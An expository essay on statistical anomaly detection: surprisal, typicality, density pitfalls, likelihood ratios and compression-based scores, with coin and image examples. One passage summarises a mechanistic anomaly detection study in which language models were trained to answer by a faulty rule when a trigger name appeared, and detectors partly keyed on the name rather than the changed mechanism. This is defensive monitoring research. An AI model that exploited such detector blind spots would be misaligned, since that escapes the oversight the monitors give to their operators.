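# Can a model report that an input is unusual without representing why? Statistical surprise and its limits

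## What does it mean to report that an input is unusual, and to represent why?

Anomaly detection is the branch of statistics and machine learning concerned with finding observations that do not fit the rest of the data. Banks use it to check card payments, security teams to check logins, and factories to monitor their machines. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from "some concept of normality". Because examples of anomalies are scarce, most methods build a model of normal data and measure how far a new item falls from it. Large language models already produce a similar measure. They learn to predict the next piece of a text and assign a probability to every piece they process, so a very low probability can serve as an alarm. People disagree about whether a model needs any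 grasp of what is wrong with an input to raise such an alarm, partly because they mean different things by the question.

Suppose customers of a shop's support chatbot usually type things like "where is my parcel?", and one afternoon a message arrives that is just a block of machine-readable data, with brackets and field names. A monitoring program could print an anomaly score, such as 9.3 where ordinary messages get between 2 and 4. It could print a flag, such as the word "unusual". Or it could print a reason, such as "this message is structured data, and customers write in sentences". A message in Finnish, or one made of random keystrokes, might well have produced the same score and the same flag.

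### From probabilities to flags

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, or −log₂ *p* in bits. A token with probability 1 has surprisal 0, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes. Suppose a message has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01. Their surprisals are 1, 2 and 6.64 bits. Probabilities multiply and logarithms add, so the whole message has probability 0.00125 and surprisal 9.64 bits, or 3.21 bits per token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here 2 to the power 3.21, which is about 9.3. Roughly, the model predicted this text as well as if it had been choosing at random among nine equally likely tokens at each step.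 The 9.3 on the shop's monitor could be a perplexity.

Entropy is the average surprisal a model's predictions imply before the outcome is known, calculated by multiplying each possible token's surprisal by its probability and adding the results. The third token had a probability of 0.01 and so a surprisal of 6.64 bits. If the model had put the remaining 0.99 on a single alternative, the entropy at that position was only 0.08 bits. If it had spread its probability evenly over a hundred tokens, the entropy was 6.64 bits, and any of them would have had the same surprisal. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), a study of how language models react to their own text, accounts for this difference with a "relative excess surprise", (*S* − *H*)/*H*, where *S* is the surprisal and *H* the entropy. It is about 81 in the first case and 0 in the second, so an improbable token is not necessarily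 unusual.

An anomaly score is any number that ranks inputs by how far they depart from a model of normal data, and surprisal is one of many. Turning a score into a flag requires a threshold. The usual method is to score a large batch of normal inputs and choose a threshold that only a small share of them exceeds. That share is the false positive rate. At 1%, a chatbot that receives 20,000 ordinary messages a day produces 200 false alarms a day. Ruff and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as a matter of how much harm each kind of error does: a missed anomaly is serious in medical diagnosis or fraud detection, whereas false alarms become intolerable when monitoring a large data stream. Keeping only the flag also loses information, because the score can't be recovered from it.

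Surprisal describes a message relative to a particular model. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that different models produce substantially different values for the same text, as does the same model after modest changes in the surrounding wording. Surprisal also doesn't show how the probability came about. Psycholinguists have worked with this for two decades in surprisal theory, the hypothesis that a word takes effort to read in proportion to its surprisal. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) describes the theory as neutral about the representations and algorithms behind the prediction. It also reports Levy's 2008 result that surprisal equals the divergence between what a reader believed about the sentence's hidden structure before the word and what the reader believes after it. Surprisal therefore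 measures the size of the revision but doesn't identify which belief changed.

*surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) compared language models on a task in which people complete sentences such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". Different models' predictions correlated well with the human answers (*hive*, *swarm*, *bee*, *nest*), but their internal representations differed starkly. If that holds for anomalies too, two models could give the shop's odd message similar surprisal even though only one of them encodes anything about the message's format, and the scores alone would not show which one does.

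### What researchers can see inside a model

To find out what a neural network represents, researchers look at its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to a recognisable property, such as the text being computer code. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict such a property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

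Showing that a model uses information present in its activations requires a causal intervention, in which the experimenter changes the activations and observes the effect on the output. Steering adds a vector to the activations, while patching overwrites them with activations from another run. G. and Lindsey could easily decode both entropy and surprise from a model's activations. When they steered along the directions that tracked surprise, the model's uncertainty about its next token rose and fell accordingly. Steering along the directions that tracked entropy in the model's own text barely changed that uncertainty, although entropy was just as easy to decode.

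### Four senses of "representing why"

The phrase "representing why" has at least four senses. Whether a detector can report that an input is unusual without representing why may depend on which sense is meant.

Most people probably think first of (a), a **description** of what is odd, such as "structured data in place of sentences". Computer scientists have long treated producing one as a separate task from detection. *Coverage-based Outlier Explanation* (2019) criticizes earlier detection methods for returning a set of anomalous items without describing why they are anomalous. *A Comprehensive Survey on Outlying Aspect Mining Methods* (2020) covers algorithms that take one given item and search for the subset of its features in which it stands out most, whereas a detector searches the whole data set for items that stand out somehow. There is no agreed form for the result. *PUPAE* (2024),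 which deals with measurements over time, lists heatmaps, rules and weighted trees among the existing proposals. It proposes instead to give the smallest change that would make the anomaly resemble some normal stretch of the data, together with the location of that stretch. For the chatbot this might be "write these fields out as a sentence and you have an ordinary delivery query", plus an example of such a query.

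A weaker sense is (b), **sensitivity** to the odd property without a description of it that the model can report. Ruff and colleagues unintentionally illustrate this with a picture of a dog among cats. Pixel by pixel, a white cat in the picture is closer to the dog than to the other cats. A detector that passes the white cat and flags the dog therefore needs features that track characteristics of cats, such as whiskers and slit pupils. It responds to the property that makes the dog unusual, but its output is a single number, which can't identify that property. A model can lack even this sensitivity. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that language models can detect a disturbance in their own activations through a signal that carries little information about what the disturbance was.

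Sense (c), knowledge of the **process** that produced the input, is the oldest in the statistical literature. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly scoring, starts from Hawkins's definition of an outlier as an observation so deviant that one suspects it "was generated by a different mechanism". The definition includes a suspicion about the cause, and a low probability can support no more than a suspicion. Some writers reserve "anomaly" for the dog, which comes from a different source, and call a LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, an outlier. Ruff and colleagues drop the distinction because essentially the same methods are used to find both.

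A correct description doesn't establish the cause either. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (2015) gives the example of an office worker who copies and prints far more than anyone else. That description is accurate and complete, but it fits both theft and an innocent deadline. In the paper's example, the reason is benign. According to *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026), even methods designed to trace causes mostly identify where an anomaly originates without explaining how it occurs, so they leave open whether the recording went wrong or the process itself changed. The difference matters to the shop because faulty software that mangles a customer's incoming message needs repair, while a stranger's program that has started talking to the chatbot needs a different response.

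The last sense, (d), requires an account of why **normal** inputs are normal. For example, customers write in sentences because they are people typing into a box on a web page. Whoever has this account can flag any input that doesn't fit it, without a theory of why that input doesn't fit. The account differs from the statistical model of normal data that every detector contains, though the two are easy to confuse. A table of frequencies records that customers write in sentences, and would record the same thing if the reason were that the shop's web page deleted all brackets.

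Mechanistic anomaly detection applies this idea to the model's own workings. It is meant to flag cases where a model's output arises for a different reason than it does on trusted data, meaning data on which people have checked the model's behaviour. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried a purely statistical version. They trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and by a faulty rule of thumb when it contained the name Bob. They then fitted detectors to the activations on easy Alice questions and scored harder questions of both kinds. A detector could do well on this test by picking up only the name. When they replaced the two names with sixteen of each kind and tested on names the detectors had not seen, performance stayed level or fell on most of the tasks they compared, in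 several cases by a lot. Some of the earlier flags, though correct, were therefore probably responses to the name in the prompt rather than to a change in how the model reached its answer.

### Responding, reporting, explaining

A system can also respond to an anomaly, report it or explain it, and experiments that measure one of these are easily mistaken for evidence about another. It responds if its behaviour changes, even if nobody notices. For example, the chatbot's next words might become less predictable after the block of data. It reports the anomaly if it produces an output telling someone that something is unusual, and explains it if it states why. Systems often respond without reporting, as when a dog pricks up its ears at a strange noise. In language models, responding and reporting can even use separate mechanisms, as G. and Lindsey found when they compared a model's implicit reaction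 to its own text with its explicit judgement of whether someone else had written part of its answer.

A language model asked "what is strange about this message?" will usually produce an answer, and may do so even when nothing is strange. Psychologists use the word confabulation for a fluent, sincere-sounding account that gives the wrong cause. A model's explanation therefore needs to be checked separately from whether it was right to flag the input.

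### The thermostat and the baggage counter

There are two conflicting intuitions about whether a model can report that an input is unusual without representing why. One is that it can, because a threshold on surprisal works like a thermostat. A thermostat switches on the heating when the room falls below 18 degrees, and nobody thinks it represents whether the window is open or the boiler has failed. Similarly, the arithmetic above produced a flag even though it had no terms for formats, sentences or customers.

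The opposing intuition is that nothing is unusual except in some respect. The best argument for it comes from Nelson Goodman's *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). Goodman considers the obvious account of what makes two things more alike than two others, which is that they have more properties in common. If a property is simply membership in some class of things, this account fails, because any two things in a world of *n* things share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties. If the world contains three messages, two ordinary queries A and B and the block of data C, then A and B share membership in {A, B} and {A, B, C}, while A and C share membership in {A, C} and {A, B, C}. Each pair shares two properties, so C is no more of an outsider than B. It becomes one only when someone decides that "written in sentences" counts and that the arbitrary class {A, C} does not. Goodman's own example is baggage at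 an airport check-in, where the spectator compares shape and colour, the pilot weight, and the passenger destination and ownership, and none of them is wrong about which bags are alike.

Goodman was writing about likeness, but his argument largely carries over to unlikeness, and it seems right. Every detector depends on some choice of respects in which inputs can differ. A thermostat's maker chose temperature, while a language model's training data and training procedure determine the respects that matter to it. But the argument does not establish that a detector's output records which respect mattered in a given case. Surprisal combines contributions from spelling, language, topic and format into a single sum that does not preserve the separate contributions. Goodman's argument therefore gives some support to the view that a working detector must have sense (b), at least in the weak form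 of being built to respond to some properties and not others. It does not support the view that the detector must have a description, and it does not address the question of origins.

Human surprise also complicates the thermostat picture. Foster and Keane (2015), in *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, divide psychological theories into those that tie surprise to low probability and those that tie it to making sense of what happened. They favour the second kind, and treat the feeling of surprise as an estimate of how much work it takes to explain an event. For example, Margaret Thatcher's death surprised few people because she was old and in poor health, while Michael Jackson's surprised many who did not know about his injuries and self-medication. Across eight experiments, the difficulty of explaining an outcome was the best predictor of how surprising people judged it.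 Foster and Keane also cite the example of two friends watching American football when a player punts on third down. The friend who does not know the game feels no surprise until the other explains why the punt was strange.

If this is right, looking for reasons is part of how people register an oddity, and it requires some account of what is normal, which is sense (d). But the theory also gives some support to the thermostat's defenders, because the events that surprise people most are the ones they find hardest to explain. A strong signal can therefore occur when knowledge of the cause, sense (c), is missing.

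## Is an improbable input always an unusual one?

An improbable input is not always an unusual one. Any particular sequence of 100 fair coin flips has a probability of (1/2)¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 1.27 × 10³⁰. An irregular sequence that begins H, T, T, H, T would not seem unusual, but 100 heads in a row would make almost anyone want to check the coin. Because the two sequences are equally improbable, a detector needs something besides improbability to tell them apart.

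### Surprisal and typicality

Each flip of a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit, so every sequence of 100 flips, including 100 heads, has a surprisal of 100 bits. A detector with a threshold on surprisal therefore has to flag all of these sequences or none.

A typicality test flags an outcome if its surprisal is far above or far below the entropy. The outcomes that pass make up the typical set, which holds nearly all the probability when there are many flips. But for 100 fair flips, the entropy is 100 bits and so is the surprisal of every sequence. Every sequence therefore passes, and the test, like the threshold, cannot distinguish one from another.

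Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. Heads has a surprisal of 0.152 bits and tails 3.32 bits. The total surprisal of 100 flips has a mean of 46.9 bits, which is the entropy of the sequence, and a standard deviation of 9.5 bits.

| Sequence of 100 flips | Surprisal, fair coin | Surprisal, 90% coin | Distance from the 90% coin's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 100 bits | 15.2 bits | 3.3 standard deviations below |
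| 90 heads, 10 tails, scattered | 100 bits | 46.9 bits | 0 |
| 90 heads, then 10 tails in a row | 100 bits | 46.9 bits | 0 |
| 50 heads, 50 tails, scattered | 100 bits | 173.7 bits | 13.3 standard deviations above |

All heads is the most probable sequence this coin can produce, about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with ten tails, so a surprisal threshold would treat it as the most normal outcome. However, about 17 trillion sequences have exactly ten tails and only one has none. About 97% of runs have between four and sixteen tails, while about 1 in 38,000 has none. The typicality test therefore flags all heads as unusual. It misses the third row, where the ten tails arrive in one block at the end, because surprisal here depends only on the number of tails, not their positions.

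The same is true of continuous measurements. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, give the example of a standard Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in many dimensions. Its density, the continuous counterpart of probability, is highest at the centre, yet nearly all samples land close to a sphere whose radius is the square root of the number of dimensions. Like the run of all heads, the centre is the most likely single outcome but almost never occurs. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, add that data from a different source can score as *more* probable than genuine data. If the genuine data follow a Gaussian and the other data follow a much narrower one with the same centre, the other data have the higher density on average. They attribute this to ordinary probability theory, not to a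 quirk of neural networks.

### Tiles, sides and areas

Trained density models often fail to detect images from outside their training distribution, and researchers have tended to blame poor estimates or the high number of dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh argue that the problem would remain even if the model were perfect. They start from the principle that a reversible change of coordinates loses no information, so with unlimited data it should not affect which items count as anomalies.

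Density scores violate this principle even in simple cases. Suppose a machine cuts square tiles, and every side length *x* between 0 and 1 metre is equally likely. The density of *x* is 1 everywhere, so no tile stands out. Now suppose the factory records the area, *y* = *x*², instead. The new density is the old one divided by the rate at which *y* changes with *x*, which is 2*x*, so *p*(*y*) = 1/(2*x*). A tile with a side of 0.1 metres now has a density of 5, and a tile with a side of 0.9 metres has a density of 0.56. Judged by density, the large tile is now nine times less normal than the small one. If the factory instead recorded *z* = 1 − (1 − *x*)², which is just as reversible, the two densities would swap. The tiles and the probabilities of ranges stay the same throughout. For example, a tenth of the tiles have sides between 0.1 and 0.2 metres, and the same tenth have areas between 0.01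 and 0.04 square metres.

Under weak conditions, a reversible change of coordinates can make any continuous distribution uniform. Every point then has the same density, just as every sequence of fair coin flips of a given length has the same probability, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can distinguish unusual points from ordinary ones.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a reversible change of coordinates can make each point's density equal a score chosen for it. The original density must be positive everywhere on a convex region, and the scores must vary continuously and stay above some positive number. Density can therefore be made to give any ranking such scores produce. In two or more dimensions, fixing the distribution in advance, as many learning methods do when they map their data onto a standard Gaussian, doesn't solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that for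 any two points, there is a continuous, reversible map that swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The proof transforms the distribution into a uniform one, rotates part of it so that the points trade places, and then undoes the first transformation.

These theorems show that knowing the true density alone is never enough to establish which points are anomalies. They do not show that density scores fail in any particular representation, and few engineers would choose a representation designed to make them fail. But the scores can fail even in the default representation. Le Lan and Dinh construct an image of 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them shades of black. About one pixel in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a very dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels. The black pixels, however, occupy a region of colour space a thousand times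 larger than the white pixels do, so the two have the same density, and density and typicality tests flag only the grey.

Text comes in discrete units, so the change-of-variables formula does not apply to it directly. Le Lan and Dinh point out that the way a system divides text into units has a comparable effect, because it determines which inputs count as the same outcome. A system that converts everything to lower case assigns the same surprisal to a message whether it is typed in capitals or in lower case.

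Density scores depend on an assumption about how anomalies are distributed. Suppose a faulty machine makes all tile *areas* equally likely. Dividing the normal density by the faulty one gives 1/(2*x*), which is 5 for the small tile and 0.56 for the large one. Using side lengths instead gives the same figures, because changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Ranking by density alone is equivalent to ranking by this ratio with a faulty machine that spreads its output evenly over whichever coordinates the factory uses. If anomalies arise in roughly that way, density works. But that assumption needs a justification, and Le Lan and Dinh complain that people who use these methods rarely give one.

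### Comparing with an alternative

The probability of an outcome's *kind* does not determine how unusual the outcome is, so it cannot replace the idea of an anomaly. It does separate all heads, the only sequence of its kind, from an irregular sequence, which is one of very many with about fifty heads. But *Causes, Coincidences, and Theories* (Griffiths, 2004), a dissertation on how people infer causes, identifies two problems. The first is that any outcome belongs to many kinds, and the proposal gives no rule for choosing among them. Four people born on 3 August are also four people born in August and four people born in the second half of the year. The second is that the ranking can be wrong even when the kinds are settled. Four heads in four flips looks more suspicious than fifteen heads and eight tails in 23 flips, in any order, even though it is more probable (0.0625 compared with 0.0584).

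The likelihood ratio avoids both problems. It divides the probability of the outcome under some alternative by its probability under the normal model, and a higher ratio is stronger evidence of an anomaly. Zhang and Wischik defend this as the principled method and credit the idea to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which they rely on, among all tests with a given false positive rate, the one that flags the highest ratios misses the fewest anomalies of the kind the alternative describes.

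A two-headed coin gives 100 heads a probability of 1, while a fair coin gives it 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the ratio is about 1.27 × 10³⁰. Multiplying this ratio by the prior odds that the coin is two-headed gives the odds after the flips. If one coin in a million is two-headed, those odds are about even after twenty heads and overwhelming after 100. For the irregular sequence the ratio is zero, because a two-headed coin can't land tails.

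The alternative can be much vaguer than this. Griffiths considers a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. For a particular sequence of *n* flips with *k* heads, the ratio is 2ⁿ divided by the product of *n* + 1 and the number of sequences with *k* heads. For 100 heads in 100 flips it is 1.26 × 10²⁸, so not knowing the bias lowers the ratio by a factor of only 101. For fifty heads in 100 flips it is 0.12, which favours the fair coin by about eight to one. The ratio also puts the short sequences in the right order, with 3.2 for the four heads and 0.71 for the fifteen heads and eight tails. To flag 100 heads, a detector therefore needs to represent only that something is off about the proportion of heads, with no specific theory of what happened to the coin. That isn't enough to flag strict alternation between heads and tails, which gets the same low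 ratio as any other sequence with fifty heads.

However, the ratio is not enough on its own either. Someone looking at the irregular sequence could propose that a trickster had arranged exactly those flips. This hypothesis gives the sequence a probability of 1, so it has the same ratio as the two-headed coin did for 100 heads. Its prior counts against it, though. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such hypotheses, one for each sequence, and if they are equally plausible, each has a prior of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which cancels the ratio. Two-headed coins exist, and that hypothesis doesn't have to split its prior among all the possible sequences. Griffiths quotes a similar point from Laplace, who imagined finding letters on a table that spell *Constantinople*. Laplace says we infer that somebody arranged them because the word is in use, not because this arrangement is less possible than the others.

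### What people count as a coincidence

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2007), in *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries*, build a psychological theory on this comparison. They define a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to the causal theory a person currently favours, but not necessarily enough to make the person accept the alternative, because its prior is so low. The likelihood ratio measures the coincidence's strength, and the prior determines whether it remains a coincidence or becomes evidence. They conclude that people judge the strength of coincidences accurately, and that superstition comes from giving strange causes too high a prior.

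Griffiths's dissertation sets out the same account and reports three experiments on it. In one, 101 Stanford students saw eight results, ranging from 47 to 99 heads out of 100. Some read that the results came from people who claimed to influence a coin by thought. Others read that the same numbers were counts of male rats born after a drug treatment meant to affect sex. Students treated 63 male rats about the same as 87 heads, and 70 male rats about the same as 99 heads. Griffiths estimated the priors behind these answers. In the groups choosing between "just a coincidence" and "compelling evidence", the median priors were 0.0004 for influencing a coin by thought and 0.23 for the drug. The model fit the answers closely, but this is not very strong evidence because he had fitted the priors to those same answers. Better evidence comes from separate groups of students who rated how likely the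 cause was. Their average ratings correlated at −0.98 with the share of the other groups who said "coincidence".

In another experiment, 93 students rated how big a coincidence it would be to meet people with certain birthdays. Every set of four birthdays has the same probability, 1 in 17.7 billion, but the students rated four birthdays on 3 August as a bigger coincidence than four on the 17th of different months, which they rated above four scattered through January. The model ranks these sets in the same order. It includes 11,358 possible regularities, such as sharing a day or a month, and gives more weight to those that fewer dates fit. Its ranking of all fourteen sets correlated with the students' at 0.92, and the correlation fell to 0.12 when Griffiths removed the preference for narrow regularities. In the third experiment, 235 students rated how coincidental the clusters looked on maps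 of bomb sites in wartime London, and the model's correlation with their ratings was 0.965.

The model also had one clear failure in the birthday experiment. It predicted that longer lists of unrelated dates would seem less coincidental, but students rated them more coincidental. When Griffiths asked 73 other students why, 23 said the dates were suspiciously evenly spaced, while 49 saw no pattern. He suggests adding even spacing to the model. That may be right, but a theory is hard to refute if it can add a pattern whenever people turn out to see one.

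Johansen and Osman (2020), in *Coincidence Judgment in Causal Reasoning*, tested the ratio model on real coincidences from a diary study and called it a "partial, but incomplete account" of how coincidental people find an event. Their version measures strength by the posterior odds, which include the prior, whereas Griffiths uses the likelihood ratio alone, so the results aren't directly comparable. They see the sense of coincidence as a signal that an event may have an unknown cause. On that view, people notice a repeated pattern, so they have a description of what is odd, sense (a), before they have any acceptable account of the process behind it, sense (c).

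This seems to conflict with Foster and Keane's finding that events are most surprising when they are hard to explain, since the ratio is large only if some explanation fits. The explanation's low prior probably accounts for much of the difference. If a friend who claims psychic powers gets eight heads in a row, psychic powers would explain the result well, but hardly anyone would accept that explanation.

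### Descriptions shorter than the data

So far the alternatives have come from somebody's knowledge of trick coins, drugs and bombs. Algorithmic information theory, which Andrei Kolmogorov and others founded in the 1960s, offers a way to cover every pattern a computer program can describe. It measures how unusual an outcome is by its **randomness deficiency**, which is its surprisal minus the length of its shortest description:

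*d*(*x*) = −log₂ *P*(*x*) − *K*(*x* | *P*)

*P* is the reference distribution, here the fair coin, and *K*(*x* | *P*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* given *P*. An irregular sequence of 100 flips usually has no program much shorter than itself, so its deficiency is near zero. A program that prints 100 heads only has to repeat one result. If that takes 20 bits in some programming language, the deficiency is 80 bits. The measure also flags the sequence that passed the typicality test. Under the 90% coin, 90 heads followed by ten tails has a surprisal of 46.9 bits, so a 30-bit program for it would give a deficiency of about 17 bits.

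Large deficiencies are rare because there are few short descriptions. Fewer than 2⁹⁰ programs are shorter than 90 bits, and each prints at most one sequence. There are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of 100 flips, so fewer than 1 in 1,024 can have a deficiency of more than 10 bits. The same holds for any reference distribution, provided that no program in the programming language is the beginning of another. The sum of 2 to the power −*K* over all outcomes is then at most 1. An outcome with a deficiency of at least *k* bits has a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ times its own term in that sum, so all such outcomes together have a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ. A threshold of 7 bits therefore keeps the false positive rate below 1%, whatever patterns the flagged outcomes have.

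The deficiency also handles the trickster, because it is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio in which the alternative gives each outcome a weight of 2 to the power −*K*. "Somebody arranged exactly these flips" is allowed as an explanation, but it has to include a description of the flips, and the length of that description cancels the gain in likelihood.

Two problems remain. One is that the length of a description depends on the programming language. Changing languages alters lengths by no more than a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for a million flips but can change whether a sequence of a hundred counts as unusual. Under the 90% coin, a hundred heads in a row has a surprisal of only 15.2 bits, so it is ordinary if its description takes 20 bits and rather suspicious if it takes 5. This is a milder form of Goodman's objection about likeness, because the language determines which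 patterns count as simple.

The other problem is that no program can compute randomness deficiency in general. Suppose a program could compute *K* for every sequence. A short program could then use it to go through all sequences in order and print the first whose shortest description exceeds a million bits. But that short program would itself be a description of the sequence, and far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. A computer can still show that a sequence is unusual by finding a short description of it, even if it isn't the shortest, because this proves that the deficiency is at least a certain size. But it can't, in general, show that a sequence is free of patterns.

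File compressors find short descriptions of a limited sort, and at least one practical detector uses them. Zhang and Wischik describe a score by Serrà and colleagues that adds an image's log probability to its compressed length. This is randomness deficiency with the sign reversed and the compressed length in place of the length of the shortest description. Zhang and Wischik, following Serrà and colleagues, interpret the score as another likelihood ratio, in which the alternative model gives higher probability to images that compress well.

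### Does flagging 100 heads take a reason?

The coin example is the best argument against the thermostat picture, on which a flag needs only a number and a threshold. A run of 100 heads has the same surprisal as any other sequence of 100 fair flips, so surprisal can't single it out. To do that, a model needs either an alternative hypothesis that predicts the heads or a description shorter than the sequence, and having either one looks very much like representing why the sequence is unusual.

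The argument can be made stricter. For any test that flags 1% of all 100-bit sequences, we can list the flagged ones in alphabetical order and identify each by its position, which takes about 94 bits to write down. If the test flags only one sequence in a billion, this saves about 30 bits. We can recover a sequence by running the test on all sequences in order and counting the flagged ones until we reach its position. So if the test's own program is short enough, everything it flags has a shorter description. In this sense, detection always involves a pattern, and I see no mathematical way around this.

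But a test can detect a pattern without anyone having that pattern in mind. Imagine a counter wired to a lamp that lights when 100 flips contain fewer than 37 heads or more than 63. With a fair coin, this happens in about 0.7% of runs. The lamp lights for 100 heads, for 100 tails and for an irregular run with 70 heads, and the person watching it can't tell which of these occurred. The device is sensitive to the proportion of heads, which is sense (b), but it doesn't describe what is odd about the run, and nothing in it corresponds to a possible cause such as a two-headed coin, a magnet or a cheat.

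Griffiths recounts how R. D. Clarke of the Prudential Assurance Company used a test of this kind to settle a wartime rumour. Many Londoners believed that German flying bombs were falling in clusters, and especially on the poorer districts. Clarke took 144 square miles of south London where 537 bombs had fallen, divided the area into small squares and counted the bombs in each. If bombs fall at random and each square is equally likely to be hit, the proportions of squares with no bombs, one bomb, two bombs and so on follow the Poisson distribution. Clarke's counts matched it. Clustering would have produced too many empty squares and too many crowded ones, so the decision to count by squares already took the suspected pattern into account. An assistant could have done all the counting and comparing without hearing the rumour. The result also does not depend on where the squares are, so rearranging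 them would leave it unchanged.

A detector's designer may know why an input is unusual even if the detector doesn't represent the reason. Clarke knew exactly what he was looking for, but designers don't always know. A common way to flag strange inputs to an image classifier is to check whether it spreads its probability over many labels. Zhang and Wischik show that this is also equivalent to a likelihood ratio against a certain alternative distribution, and they know of no work on what that distribution looks like. Similar algebra can turn almost any score into a likelihood ratio against some distribution. So every detector has an alternative hypothesis, but we can infer very little from that about what the detector or its makers represent.

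The pattern does have to suit the anomalies that actually occur. Consider a test that lights the lamp when seven arbitrarily chosen flips come up H, T, T, H, H, T, H. Its false positive rate is about 0.8%, close to the counter's, but it will never catch a two-headed coin. The counter is useful because biased coins exist and change the number of heads. Somebody may have designed it for that reason, but a casino could also have found such a test by trying a thousand arbitrary ones on old records and keeping whichever picked out coins that later proved crooked, without understanding why they worked.

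The argument from patterns is strongest when a detector has to catch regularities that nobody chose in advance, such as alternating coin flips one day and a repeated block of nine the next. The detector then has to search for a description after the sequence arrives, as a compressor does. Given H, T, H, T and so on, a compressor writes something equivalent to "HT, fifty times", so the machine contains a description of what is odd about the sequence. If it passes on only the length of the compressed file, the operator learns that the sequence was unusual but not that it alternated.

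## How do probability scores fail on real images and text?

A probability score can rate real images of an unfamiliar kind as more normal than images like the model's training data. With text, the more common problem is that a high score has many possible causes and does not show which one produced it.

### Photographs and house numbers

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) made the image failure well known. It tested Christopher Bishop's 1994 proposal to model the density of normal inputs and treat any input with a low density as novel.

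Researchers trained Glow, a generative model that can compute the exact density it gives an image, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks. They then used it to score images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers. The scores were in bits per dimension, which is an image's surprisal divided by its number of colour values. CIFAR-10 photographs that Glow had not seen averaged 3.464, and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the average house number was about 3,300 bits *less* surprising than the average photograph.

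The whole distribution of house-number scores had shifted, so a few odd images did not cause this. The same thing happened with two other types of generative model, and it persisted when the team averaged five separately trained copies of Glow. When they trained Glow on pictures of clothing, it gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing (1.833 bits per dimension compared with 2.958). However, a Glow trained on house numbers did not give photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers.

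Researchers usually measure detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a more anomalous score than a randomly chosen normal item. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) quote an AUROC of 0.064 for Glow on photographs and house numbers. Reversing the score, so that the most probable images counted as the most anomalous, would have ranked about 94% of pairs correctly.

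### Why simple images score well

Glow maps each image to a point in a space where the data should follow a Gaussian. The image's density is the Gaussian density at that point, multiplied by how much the mapping stretches space around the image. House numbers scored slightly lower than photographs on the Gaussian part, as expected, but much higher on the stretching part. The choice of coordinates therefore seemed to be the cause, and Le Lan and Dinh later proved that this choice can produce almost any ranking. But when Nalisnick and colleagues rebuilt Glow so that the stretching was the same for every image, house numbers still had the higher density.

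Their explanation is that the two collections have roughly the same average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them. They approximated the log density by a quadratic curve around the shared average. For the rebuilt Glow, the average log density of house numbers then exceeds that of photographs by

(12.3 *α*₁² + 6.5 *α*₂² + 14.5 *α*₃²) / 2*σ*²

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the differences in variance between the two collections in the three colour channels, summed over all pixels. The *α*s depend on the model's weights, and *σ*² is the variance of the Gaussian. Since squares are never negative, the approximation gives the house numbers a higher likelihood whatever weights training produces. It is crude, as the team admits, but it also predicts that moving an image's pixel values towards mid-grey, which reduces the variance, should raise the likelihood. When the team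 tested this, the likelihood rose for both collections.

Zhang and Wischik's example of a narrow Gaussian inside a wider one has the same structure. They distinguish finding outliers, for which low density is a reasonable criterion, from deciding whether an item came from another source, which may produce no outliers at all.

Another explanation is that simple images are easy to predict. Images of a single flat colour scored lowest of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Serrà and colleagues, whose score corrects for how well an image compresses, found that simpler images generally get higher likelihoods. Kim and colleagues express the general point with entropy, building on earlier work by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. Suppose a model has learned the normal distribution *P* perfectly. Normal items then have an average surprisal of *H*(*P*), the entropy of *P*. Items from another source *Q* have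 an average surprisal of *H*(*Q*) plus the divergence of *Q* from *P*, which is the extra surprisal that comes from predicting *Q* with a model of *P*. The other source therefore looks more normal whenever

*H*(*P*) > *H*(*Q*) + *D*(*Q* ‖ *P*)

A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.469 bits per flip. A two-headed coin has an entropy of 0 and a divergence of 0.152 bits from the first coin. Even a perfect model of the first coin, which more training could not improve, therefore assigns less surprisal on average to the two-headed coin's flips than to the first coin's.

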